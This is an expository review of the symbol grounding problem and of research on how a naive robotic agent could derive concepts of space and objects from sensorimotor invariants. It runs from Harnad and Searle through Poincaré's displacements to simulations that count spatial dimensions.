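# Sensorimotor invariants and symbol grounding: whether an agent that learns only from its own actions and sensations can have concepts of objects and space

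## The symbol grounding problem and what would count as solving it

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols inside a system can mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who interpret it. For example, a hotel-booking program stores the word "pool" and uses it to sort hotels. The guests know what a pool is, but nothing in the program connects the word to water, and the program would run just as well if someone replaced every "pool" with "x17". The word means something to a swimmer even if nobody is there to interpret the swimmer. The problem is to explain what the swimmer has that the program lacks, and to determine whether an artificial system could ever have it.

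One approach to the symbol grounding problem starts with movement and sensation rather than language. When an agent moves, its sensations change, and some of the ways they change, called sensorimotor invariants, are the same whatever the agent is looking at. Several researchers in robotics and perception have proposed that an agent could discover these invariants with no prior knowledge of its body or surroundings, and use them to build its notions of space and objects. If they are right, symbols could be based on something that is not itself a symbol and that no designer built in. Whether this would count as grounding depends on what grounding requires, and researchers disagree widely about that.

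### The dictionary and the room

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner looks up the characters for "zebra" and finds the characters for "horse" and "stripes". Looking those up leads only to more characters, never to what any of them mean. A learner who already speaks another language has a very hard task, though perhaps not a hopeless one. Codebreakers do something similar with ancient languages, using word frequencies and guesses about what people of the time would have written about. They can do this because they already have a language and a lifetime of experience to match the signs against.

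Harnad, a psychologist then at Princeton, is mainly concerned with a learner who has no first language. That learner cannot even begin the task, and Harnad thinks a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. In a footnote, he says the task would be just as impossible if the learner had the whole of Chinese literature, a claim that is relevant to today's language models.

Symbols, in the narrow sense used here, are tokens with arbitrary shapes that a symbol system combines by explicit rules. The rules apply only to the shapes, yet an outsider can systematically interpret the whole system as being about something. The problem is easy to overlook because the system's output makes sense to readers, who supply the meaning themselves. In Harnad's phrase, the interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

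The natural suggestion is to plug in a camera. Harnad thinks this skips the hard part. A horse casts a different pattern on the camera from every angle and in every light, and so does a donkey, and picking out the horse patterns from all the others is most of what anyone wanted explained. (His own remedy is a hybrid, in which neural networks learn to tie elementary names to categories of sensory input.)

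Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching some shapes to others. People outside pass in questions. He follows the rules and passes shapes back, and in time his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he does everything a computer running the program would do, he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, in his case or in the computer's.

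Critics answered with what Searle calls the robot reply. They claimed that a computer would understand if it were inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, and could walk about and hammer nails. Searle first notes that this reply concedes that thinking is more than symbol manipulation. He then imagines his room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, and as far as he can tell he is just getting more Chinese.

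Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, points out that the man's failure to understand does not entail that the whole system fails to. He prefers to read the argument as setting the task of explaining how a system could understand when the part that manipulates the symbols does not. Searle's answer for the original room was to have the man memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system is inside him. This answer is somewhat weaker against the robot reply, because the man cannot memorise what that reply added, which is the camera, the legs and the floor that the legs push against.

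The two thought experiments also have different targets. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes, Searle argues against neural networks as well as symbolic programs, while Harnad considers only symbolic AI and expects the problem to have a solution. Searle accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be thinking machines. But he denies that anything thinks solely because it runs the right program, and he attributes understanding to causal powers of the brain that other materials might or might not share. On that view, no learning procedure could be enough for understanding by itself, since a learning procedure is also a program. Anyone who hopes that a robot could acquire meaning through learning is therefore working on Harnad's problem, and will have to disagree with Searle at some point.

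### An agent that begins with unlabelled numbers

The man inside the robot is in nearly the same position as the "naive agent" that research on sensorimotor invariants starts from. Laflaquière and Hemion (2016), in *Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience*, define this agent as having motors, which it controls through a set of values, m; sensors, whose readings together make up a sensory state, s; and some means of processing the two. It does not know which number bends an elbow and which turns a neck, that a given reading comes from a light sensor, or that it has a body in a space at all. The state of the world outside, e, influences the readings, but the agent has no direct access to it, as *Discovering space* (2018) makes explicit. The relation is written s = F_e(m), which means that in surroundings e, the body position m produces the sensory state s.

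Nobody in this research assumes that the sensor readings mean anything to the agent at first. According to *Grounding Perception* (2018), a naive agent cannot interpret any sensory input, and a feature extractor does not help because it only turns the input into another code the agent cannot interpret. This is close to Searle's argument that manipulating symbols is not enough to understand them.

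The proposed solution is for the agent to learn how its motor commands affect its sensor readings. Suppose its sensor sits over a long straight line. One command slides the sensor along the line and leaves the reading unchanged, while other commands change it. An agent that has learned this can tell a line from a dot by which movements leave the reading unchanged, without anyone telling it which is which. For objects, Laflaquière and Hemion give the example of a bottle. An agent that "sees" the cap can predict that a certain movement will bring the label into view, and the prediction holds wherever the bottle stands.

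In *Space as an invention of biological organisms*, Terekhov and O'Regan (2013) argue that a notion of space could emerge from "compensable" changes, which are sensory changes that an agent can undo by moving. For example, if something in front of the agent shifts left, its sensory readings change, and the agent can restore them by shifting left too. Terekhov and O'Regan also argue that this notion could emerge without physical space existing.

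The man in Searle's robot gets his rules from somebody else, and nothing in the story lets him find out that some of the characters he sends out affect the characters that come in. A naive agent has exactly that information and makes its own rules from it. Searle could reply that a man who kept careful records would learn a great deal about which squiggles follow which, and nothing else. But the man might also notice that certain sequences of outgoing characters always bring back an earlier incoming one, and guess that he was steering something. He would be guessing with a human mind, which already has the idea of steering, so the thought experiment is not much of a guide to what an agent without that idea could learn.

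Laflaquière and Hemion say that a naive agent cannot be a blank slate, because something has to make it act and process what it receives. They give it two drives, one to explore at random and one to predict its own sensory and motor experience. Some philosophers would be suspicious of even these drives.

### How strict should the standard be?

The strictest standard comes from Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, a 2005 review of fifteen years of proposed solutions. They hold that an agent must work out the meanings of its symbols from scratch, and they turn this into a "zero semantical commitment condition", or Z condition, with three clauses:

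- The agent may not start with any semantic resources already installed.
- Nobody who already understands the symbols may upload semantic resources from outside.
- The agent may have capacities of its own, such as sensors, actuators and algorithms, so long as none of them is already semantic.

Taddeo and Floridi examine eight proposals and find that none passes the test. For Harnad's proposal, for example, they imagine a robot with a video camera and a neural network that is supposed to form a category such as "quadruped animal" by itself. If the network learns from labelled examples, a person has supplied the labels. If it learns without labels, a person still has to build in the biases that steer it towards some groupings rather than others, and check afterwards whether the groupings make sense. Taddeo and Floridi conclude that in both cases the meaning came from outside the robot.

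The argument about labels is convincing, but the argument about unlabelled learning is weaker. Every learner has biases, including infants, and the third clause allows the agent non-semantic resources, so the argument works only if a built-in bias counts as a semantic resource. Taddeo and Floridi count it as one, but a critic could well disagree. Checking the agent's groupings doesn't prove much either, because a person who inspects them after training learns something without changing them.

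In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008), an AI researcher who worked with robots, has the same worry about designers but thinks that engineers have dealt with it. He considers a symbol grounded when the system has an effective method for deciding which things the symbol applies to, typically a classifier that works on sensor data. By that measure, robots seem to have had grounded symbols since the early 1970s, when one named Shakey could obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner.

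Steels concedes that critics of robots like Shakey were right that the meanings belonged to the programmers, who decided what "big" and "pyramid" would mean in practice and coded the methods by hand. Training a robot on examples only partly solves this problem, because a person still picks the examples and the words still come from an existing human language. Steels therefore asks for robots that generate their own distinctions, methods for applying them, and symbols. He reports that his team's robots do this in experiments where they invent names for colours and settle on a shared vocabulary, and he cites their near-total success in the naming game as evidence.

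He also thinks that meaning requires a task, and that a feature of the world is meaningful to an agent if it matters for something the agent is doing. A mushroom's colour is meaningful to a forager if it separates the poisonous mushrooms from the rest, but if shape separates them instead, only shape is meaningful.

Müller, a philosopher, accepts the link between meaning and goals and uses it to criticize everyone else. He objects that Steels's robots succeed only by a criterion that the programmers set. He asks "Success to whom?", because nothing is at stake for the robots themselves. He grants that they model part of what language does, but argues that modelling language doesn't produce it, just as a model of lactation doesn't produce milk.

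His argument against the Z condition is longer and draws on the solution proposed by Taddeo and Floridi, who devised the condition. Their 2007 paper, *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, describes a robot that enters one internal state in dark places and another in light ones. The robot's interactions with its surroundings cause these states, which serve as the first meanings of its symbols. The purpose of an action plays no part, and this is supposed to keep the proposal from assuming any meaning in advance.

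Müller poses a dilemma for this. If the robot is not trying to do anything, then no way of pairing symbols with states is better than any other, nothing it does can succeed or fail, and it has no more meaning than a sunflower turning towards the sun. If it is trying to do something, it has a goal, but Taddeo and Floridi had faulted rival robots for having a built-in criterion of success. He concludes that nobody, including Taddeo and Floridi, can meet the condition. In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, Müller (2009) had presented a related paradox for the theory that the mind is a computer. If the mind computes over meaningful symbols, the meaning is there before the computing starts, and if it computes over meaningless ones, it lacks the intentional processes that grounding would need.

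An agent can use a symbol correctly only if it could also use it incorrectly, and that requires a standard of correct use. Müller adds that having goals is not enough for having meanings, since on his account plants and protozoa have goals but no semantics. This leaves room for a compromise that he does not spell out. If goals can exist without meanings, then a designer who gives an agent a goal does not necessarily give it a meaning, and the third clause of the Z condition should permit the goal. Taddeo and Floridi themselves say that the goal-oriented behaviour of plants can evolve through chemistry, without semantic resources. A further question is whether a drive to predict one's own sensations is also a goal that involves no semantics.

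Müller ends by dividing the grounding problem into an easy and a hard problem, as David Chalmers did for consciousness. The easy problem is to explain the abilities and functions that go with meaning, and to reproduce them in artificial agents. The hard problem is to explain how physics gives rise to meaning. He thinks the experience of understanding is part of understanding, so the hard problem includes the problem of consciousness and may be ill-formed if that problem is. He advises working on the easy problem, which is easy only by comparison. Even for this problem, he cites an objection from Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues that existing robots lack the right functional organisation because they have no desires and no life to lose.

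Harnad had reached much the same conclusion in 1990. He proposed a formal test of whether something is a symbol system in the strict sense, and a behavioural test of whether it can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He wrote that passing both would not guarantee that the system had captured subjective meaning, but that nobody could hope to get closer.

In *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) treat grounding as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no verdict, and measure it for a stated context and kind of meaning. Their example is a kitchen robot that hears "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl". One can check whether "red" and "mug" keep their meanings inside the robot, whether the full command leads it to the right mug, and whether success at such tasks shaped its internal states. Dimming the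 lights or garbling a word tests whether its interpretation shifts a little or jumps to another object. If the robot learned "left of" and "behind" separately, one can also test whether it copes with "the red mug behind the bowl" in a new kitchen. Quigley and Maynard also require that the mechanism be inside the agent and, for strong claims, that the agent acquired it by learning or evolution. Evolution therefore counts in the agent's favour here, whereas under the first clause of the Z condition it seems to count against the agent.

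### Five requirements

Most of these standards concern words, which a naive agent doesn't have. But it might have internal states that amount to concepts. The standards that fare best in the argument can be restated for such states as follows.

1. The agent's internal states depend on things in the world through the agent's own sensors and actions.
2. The structure of those states matches the structure of the things.
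3. The states are about one thing and not another.
4. The agent can be wrong by a standard of its own.
5. The agent can recombine the states, and can use them when the thing is absent.

This is a working list that nobody in the debate has endorsed in this form. A reader who rejects one of the items should discount any verdicts that depend on it.

The learner with the dictionary has no states that depend on things through the learner's own senses, and every proposal involving a robot tries to supply that dependence. Matching structure means that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. If the cup is between the plate and the jug, the state for the cup stands in a corresponding relation to the states for the plate and the jug. The "icons" in Harnad's theory, inner analogues that keep the shape of a sensory pattern, are one version of matching structure.

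The demand that a state be about one thing and not another comes from a question that Taddeo and Floridi ask. If an agent uses its stored image of one white horse to stand for all horses, they ask what makes the image stand for horses, when it could equally well stand for white things or four-legged things. The demand that the agent have a standard of its own comes from Müller. The last item comes from the zebra example, in which someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and can then identify a zebra on first meeting one.

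The list excludes conscious experience because that belongs to the hard problem of consciousness, and experiments on how an agent learns are unlikely to settle whether the agent experiences anything.

A thermostat is a good first test, because people have argued over it for decades. In a simple one, a metal strip bends as it warms and opens a switch. The bend depends on the temperature of the room, and the switch controls the furnace, so the device also affects what it senses. It has a little matching structure too, since the strip bends more in a warmer room. Beyond that it does badly, because the bend also varies with the temperature of the strip itself and of the patch of wall behind it, and nothing in the device makes the bend represent one of these temperatures rather than the others.

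The thermostat also cannot make a mistake of its own. If someone puts a lamp under it, the furnace stays off and the room goes cold. The owner calls that an error, but the switch is open, as it should be when the strip is warm. The temperature setting is the standard of whoever turned the dial, not the thermostat's own. The device also cannot combine its states, or use one of them when the corresponding temperature is absent. The computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to grant thermostats some beliefs. Searle disagrees and declares, without argument, that any theory on which they have beliefs is false. The list also excludes the thermostat, but for stated reasons, and a more elaborate device might do better on some of the criteria.

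A street map has nearly the opposite failing. Its structure closely matches the town's, but it has no sensors, so when the city closes a street, the map stays the same until someone prints a new one. The same pattern of lines would fit any town with the same layout, so the people who make and use the map determine which town it represents. It can be out of date only by the standard of a traveller who needs to get somewhere, and the traveller is the one who combines the streets into a route, even from a hotel room miles away. A simulation may show that an agent's internal states have the same structure as the space around it, which is a real finding, but a map also has that structure.

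Suppose a person reaches for the wine and pours vinegar. Her grasp of where the bottle stands depends on her own eyes and hands, and it fits how the things on the table are arranged. She meant to pour wine, so when she takes a sip, she learns that she was wrong by her own standard. She can also think about wine when there is none in the house. Of the five demands, she least clearly meets the one that a thought be about one thing and not another, because philosophers have not agreed on what makes her thought about wine and not about anything that looks like wine. A robot should not have to meet a higher standard on that point than she does.

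However, she fails the Z condition on a strict reading. She was born hungry, with eyes and a brain that evolution had shaped, and she learned the word "wine" from people who already knew it. Müller makes a similar objection about whole species, whose capacity for meaning developed over generations through the kind of inheritance that the condition seems to rule out. Taddeo and Floridi could answer that they were setting a condition on explanations, not on agents. People have meanings, and the open question is how meanings could arise where there were none. That is a fair answer, but it implies that a robot that breaches the condition may still have internal states with meaning. The breach only means that the robot's designers supplied part of what made those states possible, and someone still has to work out how large a part.

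## What a sensorimotor invariant is

Working out how much of an agent's knowledge came from its designers first requires a precise account of what the agent could find for itself. In the equation s = F_e(m), the agent has only the pairs of m and s that it has collected so far. It has no access to e or to the whole map F_e.

F_e captures everything that affects the readings, including the lengths of the agent's limbs, the quirks of its sensors and the geometry of the space it moves in. The environmental state e is a state of the whole environment, not a position in space. *Discovering space* points out that if the only thing that can change is an object that switches between four colours, then e has four values. For simplicity, researchers usually assume that the motors reach their commanded positions at once, and that s carries information only about the outside world, since a sense of the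 body's posture would repeat m.

A sensorimotor invariant is a relation among motor and sensory states that holds for every state e of the environment. An agent can't find one from sensations alone. *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2015) describes a simple agent that slides two light sensors along a line with a single motor. As it moves, its two readings trace a curve. If someone rearranges the lamps, the same movements produce a completely different curve, and the agent can't tell from the two curves that it has covered the same stretch of line twice.

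### The point of view

Now suppose the agent has a second motor that does the same job as the first, so its position on the line is x = m₁ + m₂. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agent has one light sensor, and there is one lamp, two units above the line. The sensor's reading is 1 divided by the squared distance to the lamp.

| Motor state (m₁, m₂) | Position x | Lamp above 5 | Lamp above 8 | Lamp above 4.5 |
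|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 5 | 0.250 | 0.077 | 0.235 |
| (2, 3) | 5 | 0.250 | 0.077 | 0.235 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.235 |

The first two motor states give the same reading in every column, and would do so under any arrangement of lamps, because the motors affect the reading only through their sum. The third matches them once, by coincidence, when the lamp hangs halfway between positions 4 and 5.

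The "point of view" of a motor state mᵢ is the set of all motor states mⱼ that produce the same sensation as mᵢ in every environment e, so that F_e(mⱼ) = F_e(mᵢ) for all e. Here each point of view is a slanted line, m₁ + m₂ = x, in the plane of motor values. When the lamps move, the sensation at a given point of view changes, but the set of motor states stays the same. With only one motor, each point of view would contain a single motor state, so the agent would have no equivalent motor states to discover.

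An agent can't check every environment, so it can only group motor states that have produced the same sensations so far, and split a group when its members produce different sensations in a new environment. An agent that had encountered only the lamp above 4.5 would put all three rows of the table in one group. Leaving noise aside, an agent's groups start out too large and shrink with experience.

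People have points of view in this sense too. Someone can hold a fingertip still on a table while moving the elbow up and down, and the finger keeps feeling the same spot. Laflaquière and colleagues simulate a similar arm that moves in a plane and carries a small artificial retina at its tip. Its four joints control only three things, the retina's two coordinates and the direction it faces, so one degree of freedom is left over. The postures that share a retinal position and direction therefore form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of joint angles.

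The program drew 2,500 postures at random, traced the loop through each one, and measured the distances between the loops in joint space. Together, the loops had the structure of a plane combined with a circle, which is correct because the retina can be anywhere in a flat region and face any direction within it. Nothing in the procedure specified a plane or a circle. However, to save time, the program traced the loops using a formula for how the joints move the tip, which a naive agent would not know.

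Some invariants involve more than one environment. Suppose the surroundings shift and, from each of two starting positions, the agent can move its sensor to recover the sensation it had there before the shift. *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (2019) notes that the two old sensor positions and the two new ones form a parallelogram, whatever the surroundings contain. An agent could find this relation only by trying more than one posture in more than one environment.

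### Three other things called invariants

The word "invariant" has several related uses that are easy to confuse. Suppose a robot with a camera on its arm is approaching a red ball.

Harnad (1992), in *Connecting Object to Symbol in Modeling Cognition*, asks how the robot could learn to name the ball. It has to find something in its sensory input that stays the same each time a red ball appears and that distinguishes red balls from whatever they might be confused with. Roundness distinguishes them from red boxes, and colour distinguishes them from green balls. The robot learns such features by sorting things and finding out when it has sorted them wrongly. Harnad builds a larger model on this step, but the step itself doesn't require the robot to move, because it could learn the same features from labelled photographs.

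James J. Gibson, the American psychologist who founded the ecological approach to perception, looked for invariants in the light that reaches a moving observer. As the robot approaches the ball at a steady speed, the ball's apparent size divided by the rate at which that size is growing gives roughly the time left before contact, whatever the ball's actual size. Pak (2023) remarks in *Sensorimotor Contingencies* that such laws apply to any agent that senses the same information and moves in similar ways. But the robot can use this law only if it can already measure apparent size, which a naive agent that receives its pixels in a shuffled order cannot do at first.

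Engineers build a third kind of invariance into neural networks. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every place in an image, so when the ball shifts to the left, the network's response shifts with it. Engineers chose this design before the network saw any data, because they knew that images are laid out in space and that a ball is still a ball when it moves to the left. The design doesn't help much when the ball approaches, because its image then grows instead of shifting. To handle changes in size, engineers have to build in another symmetry or train the network on balls of many sizes.

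Unlike all of these, the sensorimotor invariant is a relation between the robot's own movements and does not depend on the ball. The robot can bring its camera up to the ball by leaning forward or by stretching out its arm. If both movements leave the camera in the same place and facing the same way, their readings match, and they would still match if somebody swapped the ball for a shoe. The invariant is therefore a promising basis for a notion of space, but it is no use for forming a notion of a ball.

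To learn about balls, the agent needs relations that hold in some environments and fail in others. Laflaquière (2018), in *A Sensorimotor Perspective on Grounding the Semantic of Simple Visual Features*, also calls these invariants, although they don't meet the definition above. His agent has 25 light-sensitive cells scattered at random over a disc, each with its own arbitrary way of turning light into a number. It makes 1,000 small random movements over each of 2,000 patches of shading, and a standard matrix calculation then finds the directions of movement that change the readings. No direction changes them on a uniform patch, while on an edge one direction does and movement along the edge does not. So F_e(m) = F_e(0) for certain movements m, and the agent can work out the edge's orientation from which movements these are. The relation holds for edges of any colour but not in every environment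 e, so the agent can use it to learn about what is in front of it.

### Perceiving as mastery

Much of this research grew out of a theory that the psychologist O'Regan and the philosopher Noë set out in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001). The brain receives nerve impulses in both seeing and hearing, and they argue that the two differ because they obey different "sensorimotor contingencies", the rules by which movements change sensations. Blinking blanks out what a person sees but not what she hears. Walking towards a bell makes it louder without changing its pitch, whereas walking towards a house makes its image spread outwards.

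Some of these rules come from the sense organ and others from the thing perceived. A coin looks elliptical when tilted, which astonished one patient who had been born blind and had just gained sight. O'Regan and Noë propose that the visual quality of a shape is the set of all the distortions it would undergo if it or the viewer moved. Their simplest case is again the long straight line. Moving the eye along it would not change the stimulation even if the retina were corrugated or the optic nerve scrambled. The naive agent depends on this invariance because it has no information about how its sensors encode anything.

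Their best-known illustration also involves scrambling. A sea monster has mixed up the cables of a remote-controlled submarine, and the engineers on the surface have to press buttons and watch the dials to work out what each one is connected to. The illustration makes the task look easier than it is for a naive agent, because the engineers know that the submarine has cameras and mechanical arms and that it is moving through space. They only have to match the controls to things they already know about.

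A contingency doesn't have to be an invariant in the strict sense. Pak describes an infant whose arm is tied by a ribbon to a mobile above the cot, so that the mobile moves when she moves her arm. This contingency disappears when somebody unties the ribbon. Pak calls such physical relations constraints, and distinguishes them from the habits an agent develops by exploiting them, such as the infant's way of playing with the mobile. Points of view are constraints, because an arm with a spare joint has them whether or not its owner ever uses them.

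According to O'Regan and Noë, seeing is exploring while exercising mastery of the relevant contingencies. The mastery is practical, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, and most people could not put it into words. A missile's guidance system has some of this mastery because it is tuned to how its target's image shifts and shrinks as the missile turns and slows. O'Regan and Noë add that what counts as mastery depends on the system's purpose, so the same device installed as a fairground ride would have to lunge about differently. This returns to Müller's question of whose standard of success applies, which for the missile is clearly the engineers'.

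The theory makes one claim about learning and another about conscious experience. The first is that actions change sensations in lawful ways, that some of these laws don't depend on how the senses encode things, and that a brain or a machine could learn them. The second is that mastering the laws, and using that mastery in thought and planning, explains why seeing feels like anything at all. In reply to critics, O'Regan and Noë add that perception has "bodiliness" and "grabbiness". When a person looks at a book on the table, her slightest movement changes what she senses (bodiliness), and any sudden movement of the book grabs her attention (grabbiness). Neither is true of a book in the next room that she is only thinking about. O'Regan and Noë believe that this closes the gap between physical processes and felt experience.

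Research on naive agents depends only on the first claim. An agent could discover that its elbow is redundant without having any subjective experience.

### What the critics said

The journal printed the theory with many commentaries, and several commentators object that people can perceive without moving. People see in dreams, hear while lying still, and don't go blind when paralysed. O'Regan and Noë reply that perceiving requires knowledge of what movement would do, not movement itself. A paralysed person can therefore see if she once had some control over what she saw. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can refute it by holding a perceiver still.

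Other commentators defend internal representations, which the theory had seemed to reject. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick points out that rats learn the layout of a maze before they have any use for it, and that a cruise missile steers by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Benjamin Tatler, a biologist, notes that learning how a movement changes a sensation requires some record of the sensation from before the movement. O'Regan and Noë concede most of this. They accept that the visual system stores information and that the brain must represent the laws of contingency somehow, and deny only that seeing consists in having a representation. This concession is compatible with the naive agent, which has to store pairs of m and s anyway.

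The objections about machines are more serious. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio describe a robot that plays ping-pong, learns its own contingencies and uses them to win, and they find it implausible that it has any visual experience. Ned Block observes that the contingencies of a paralysed and almost blind person would be simple enough to program into a laptop. O'Regan and Noë answer that a laptop has no body and so lacks practical mastery, and that the ping-pong robot is too simple because it lacks intentions, thoughts and concepts. But if an agent needs concepts to perceive in their full sense, it can't get its first concepts from perceiving in that sense. Researchers who want to build concepts from contingencies therefore have to start with something simpler than what O'Regan and Noë call seeing.

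Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, criticizes seven lines of evidence that Noë had offered in a later book, and concludes that action helps cause vision but is not part of what vision is. Noë still holds the stronger view, which he now calls "actionism". The dispute matters much less here than it does to a theory of perception, because movement can be how an agent learns about space even if it only helps cause the development of sight. Two of the original commentators, Veijo Virsu and Simo Vanni, take almost exactly this position, holding that movement is necessary while perceptual mechanisms evolve and develop, but that vision can work without it afterwards.

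### Three hard cases

A permanent smudge on the robot's camera lens would not affect the points of view, because two postures that put the camera in the same place would still show the same scene with the same smudge. *Discovering space* treats any fixed processing that the agent can't control as part of its unknown body, which would include the smudge. The smudge would be a problem only if it hid so much that the agent could no longer tell different positions apart.

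Still, the smudge shows how broad the definition is. If it keeps one pixel permanently dark, then "this pixel is dark" holds for every m and every e, which makes it formally an invariant, though it has nothing to do with space. The agent has to go somewhere else to recognise it as a smudge, because a blank wall would also look the same after every movement in one place. And if somebody cleans the lens, the smudge turns out to have been part of e. The theorist draws the boundary between the agent's body and its environment, and the agent has no access to it.

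If the robot's base is fixed at the centre of a square room with four identical walls, swinging the whole arm through a quarter turn leaves the readings unchanged. A robot that knew only this room would therefore treat four different directions as one point of view. A single visit to an ordinary room would correct the mistake, but if every room had the same symmetry, the robot would never discover it. Laflaquière and colleagues accept this, and say that such an altered notion of space would suit the agent perfectly well as long as it worked in every environment the agent met.

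That is true, but "every e" could mean every possible environment or only those the agent will actually meet. The robot has made a mistake on the first reading but not on the second, at least until someone hangs up a picture. It will then expect the same view after a quarter turn and get a different one. Such a failed prediction is the best candidate so far for an error by the agent's own standard, which was the fourth of the five requirements.

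In the last and most serious case, the robot has one extra motor value that adjusts how sensitive its camera is to light. Raising this value changes the readings in any room that isn't completely dark, so by definition it takes the robot to a new point of view, although the camera hasn't moved. Laflaquière and colleagues make the same observation about an adjustable pupil, which their method would record as one more dimension alongside position and direction. Points of view therefore reflect every way the agent can change its own input, without distinguishing movements through space from the rest. To identify the movements, the agent needs further evidence, and one possible source is the changes that the world makes and the agent can undo.

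## Space as the changes an agent can cancel by moving

When a red ball rolls a metre away from someone, the image in her eye changes, and she can restore the original image by walking a metre after the ball. If the ball stays where it is and turns blue, she can't restore the image by moving. Terekhov and O'Regan (2016), in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, use the rolling ball to introduce the French mathematician Henri Poincaré's idea that people learn about space through the changes they can cancel by moving.

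### Poincaré's two spheres

In *On the Foundations of Geometry* (1898), Poincaré compares two changes in which an observer sees blue give way to red. In the first, a sphere with one blue half and one red half turns in front of her. In the second, a liquid in a vase changes colour in a chemical reaction. She can see the blue of the sphere again by walking round it, but no movement of hers brings back the blue of the liquid. Poincaré calls the first change a displacement and the second an alteration.

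She can draw this distinction without knowing any geometry. She has to recognise a sensation when it returns and know which changes she made herself. Poincaré thinks she knows this because her own movements are voluntary and come with muscular sensations. A naive agent can apply the same test, since it can compare sensory states and knows when it has sent a motor command.

Suppose that a second sphere, half green and half yellow, makes the same turn. The change from green to yellow looks nothing like the change from blue to red, yet people call both the same displacement. Poincaré argued that they do so because the same walk cancels both changes, and the observer recognizes the walk by how it feels in her muscles. She can therefore sort changes by the movements that cancel them, regardless of how the changes look.

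Poincaré adds in *Science and Hypothesis* that a motionless being could never have acquired the idea of space, because it would have had no reason to distinguish displacements from alterations. Whether an observer can cancel a change also depends on the object. If it bends or spreads as it moves, she can't put her eyes and hands back in the same relation to all of its parts, so she can't recover her earlier sensations. She can cancel some changes in solid bodies, and Poincaré concludes that without solid bodies there would be no geometry.

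He also thinks that geometry requires more than these experiences. People assume that two displacements in a row add up to another displacement. In mathematical terms, displacements form a "group". Poincaré argues that pure reasoning can't prove this, and that experience can't either, because no movement ever cancels a change exactly. When a change fits the rule only roughly, people treat it as a perfect displacement plus a small alteration. For example, they say that a metal bar carried across a warm room has moved and also expanded slightly. On his account, the mind already contains models of various groups, and experience only helps it choose the one that fits best.

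Researchers working on naive agents have adopted the first half of this theory and mostly left out the second. Poincaré therefore only partly supports their position, because he explicitly says that the mind builds the notion of space from elements that already exist in it. A program that learns from compensation also needs some element to start with, even if only a rule for deciding when two sensations are close enough to count as the same.

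The geometry the mind chooses depends on its surroundings. Poincaré imagines a world inside a large sphere, hot at the centre and at absolute zero at the edge, where every body shrinks as it cools. Its inhabitants would shrink as they walked outwards, and their steps would shorten, so they would never reach the edge and would think their world infinite. They could still cancel the changes around them by moving, because their own bodies would shrink in the same way as everything else. They would develop a geometry that differed from Euclid's but worked well in their world.

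Jean Nicod, a French philosopher and logician who had worked with Bertrand Russell, took the project further by trying to build geometry from relations among sensations, chiefly that one sensation follows another and that two sensations are completely alike. Terekhov and O'Regan credit him with showing that the order of sensations can reveal which places are next to each other. His thesis was published with a preface by Russell in 1924, the year Nicod died at about thirty. Gandon (2023), in *Interpretation, Logic and Philosophy*, thinks it never had the influence it deserved. Few people pursued this line of research until computer scientists applied it to robots.

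### Counting the dimensions of space

In *Is there something out there?*, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) turned Poincaré's distinction into a procedure. Their simulated organism works out the number of dimensions of its space without any information about how its inputs and outputs are wired.

The procedure needs three rounds of very small changes around one starting state. In the first round the world holds still while the agent moves at random and counts how many independent ways its sensory state can vary. Call this number A. In the second round the agent keeps still while the world changes, which gives a number W. In the third round both change at once, which gives B. If the agent and the world affected the sensors in entirely different ways, B would equal A + W. Any shortfall comes from sensory changes that either of them could produce, and these are the ones that the agent can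 cancel. Their number is

d = A + W − B.

The same arithmetic applies to a floor and a wall. Each has two dimensions and together they span three, so they share 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 dimension, the line where they meet.

*A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues, 2018) applies the formula to a simulated head with two eyes. The head and each eye can turn about three axes, so A = 9. Three lamps can each move in two directions on a sphere centred on the head, so W = 6. When everything moves, the outputs of the 40 light-sensitive cells vary in 12 independent ways. The result is 9 + 6 − 12 = 3, which corresponds to the three ways the lamps can rotate together around the head and the head can turn to follow them. If the head and the lamps could also shift from place to place, the correct answer would be 6.

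Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues had already obtained a 6 from a more complicated body in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors* (2003). Their simulated rat's head has 40 light-sensitive cells in each eye, two ears and eight whiskers. The program scrambles these 90 signals into 300 numbers before the learning algorithm receives them. It also scrambles the motor commands, so that 300 motor values jointly determine 16 controls. Six controls place and turn the head, and each eye has three for its direction, one for its pupil and one for its eyelids.

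When the world was still, the algorithm found 14 independent sensory changes. One might expect 16, but an eye's pupil and eyelids both only change how much light enters. Moving nine light sources, each in three dimensions, produced 27 independent changes. The two sets together spanned 35 dimensions, so they shared 14 + 27 − 35 = 6. This is the correct number, because a rigid object in ordinary space can shift in three directions and turn about three axes.

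The algorithm also found motor commands that produce these six changes. Random commands had moved the head, gaze and eyelids in unrelated ways, whereas these commands moved the head as one rigid piece. Each movement was an arbitrary mixture of shifting and turning. Philipona and colleagues had a mathematical method for separating the two and were still testing it.

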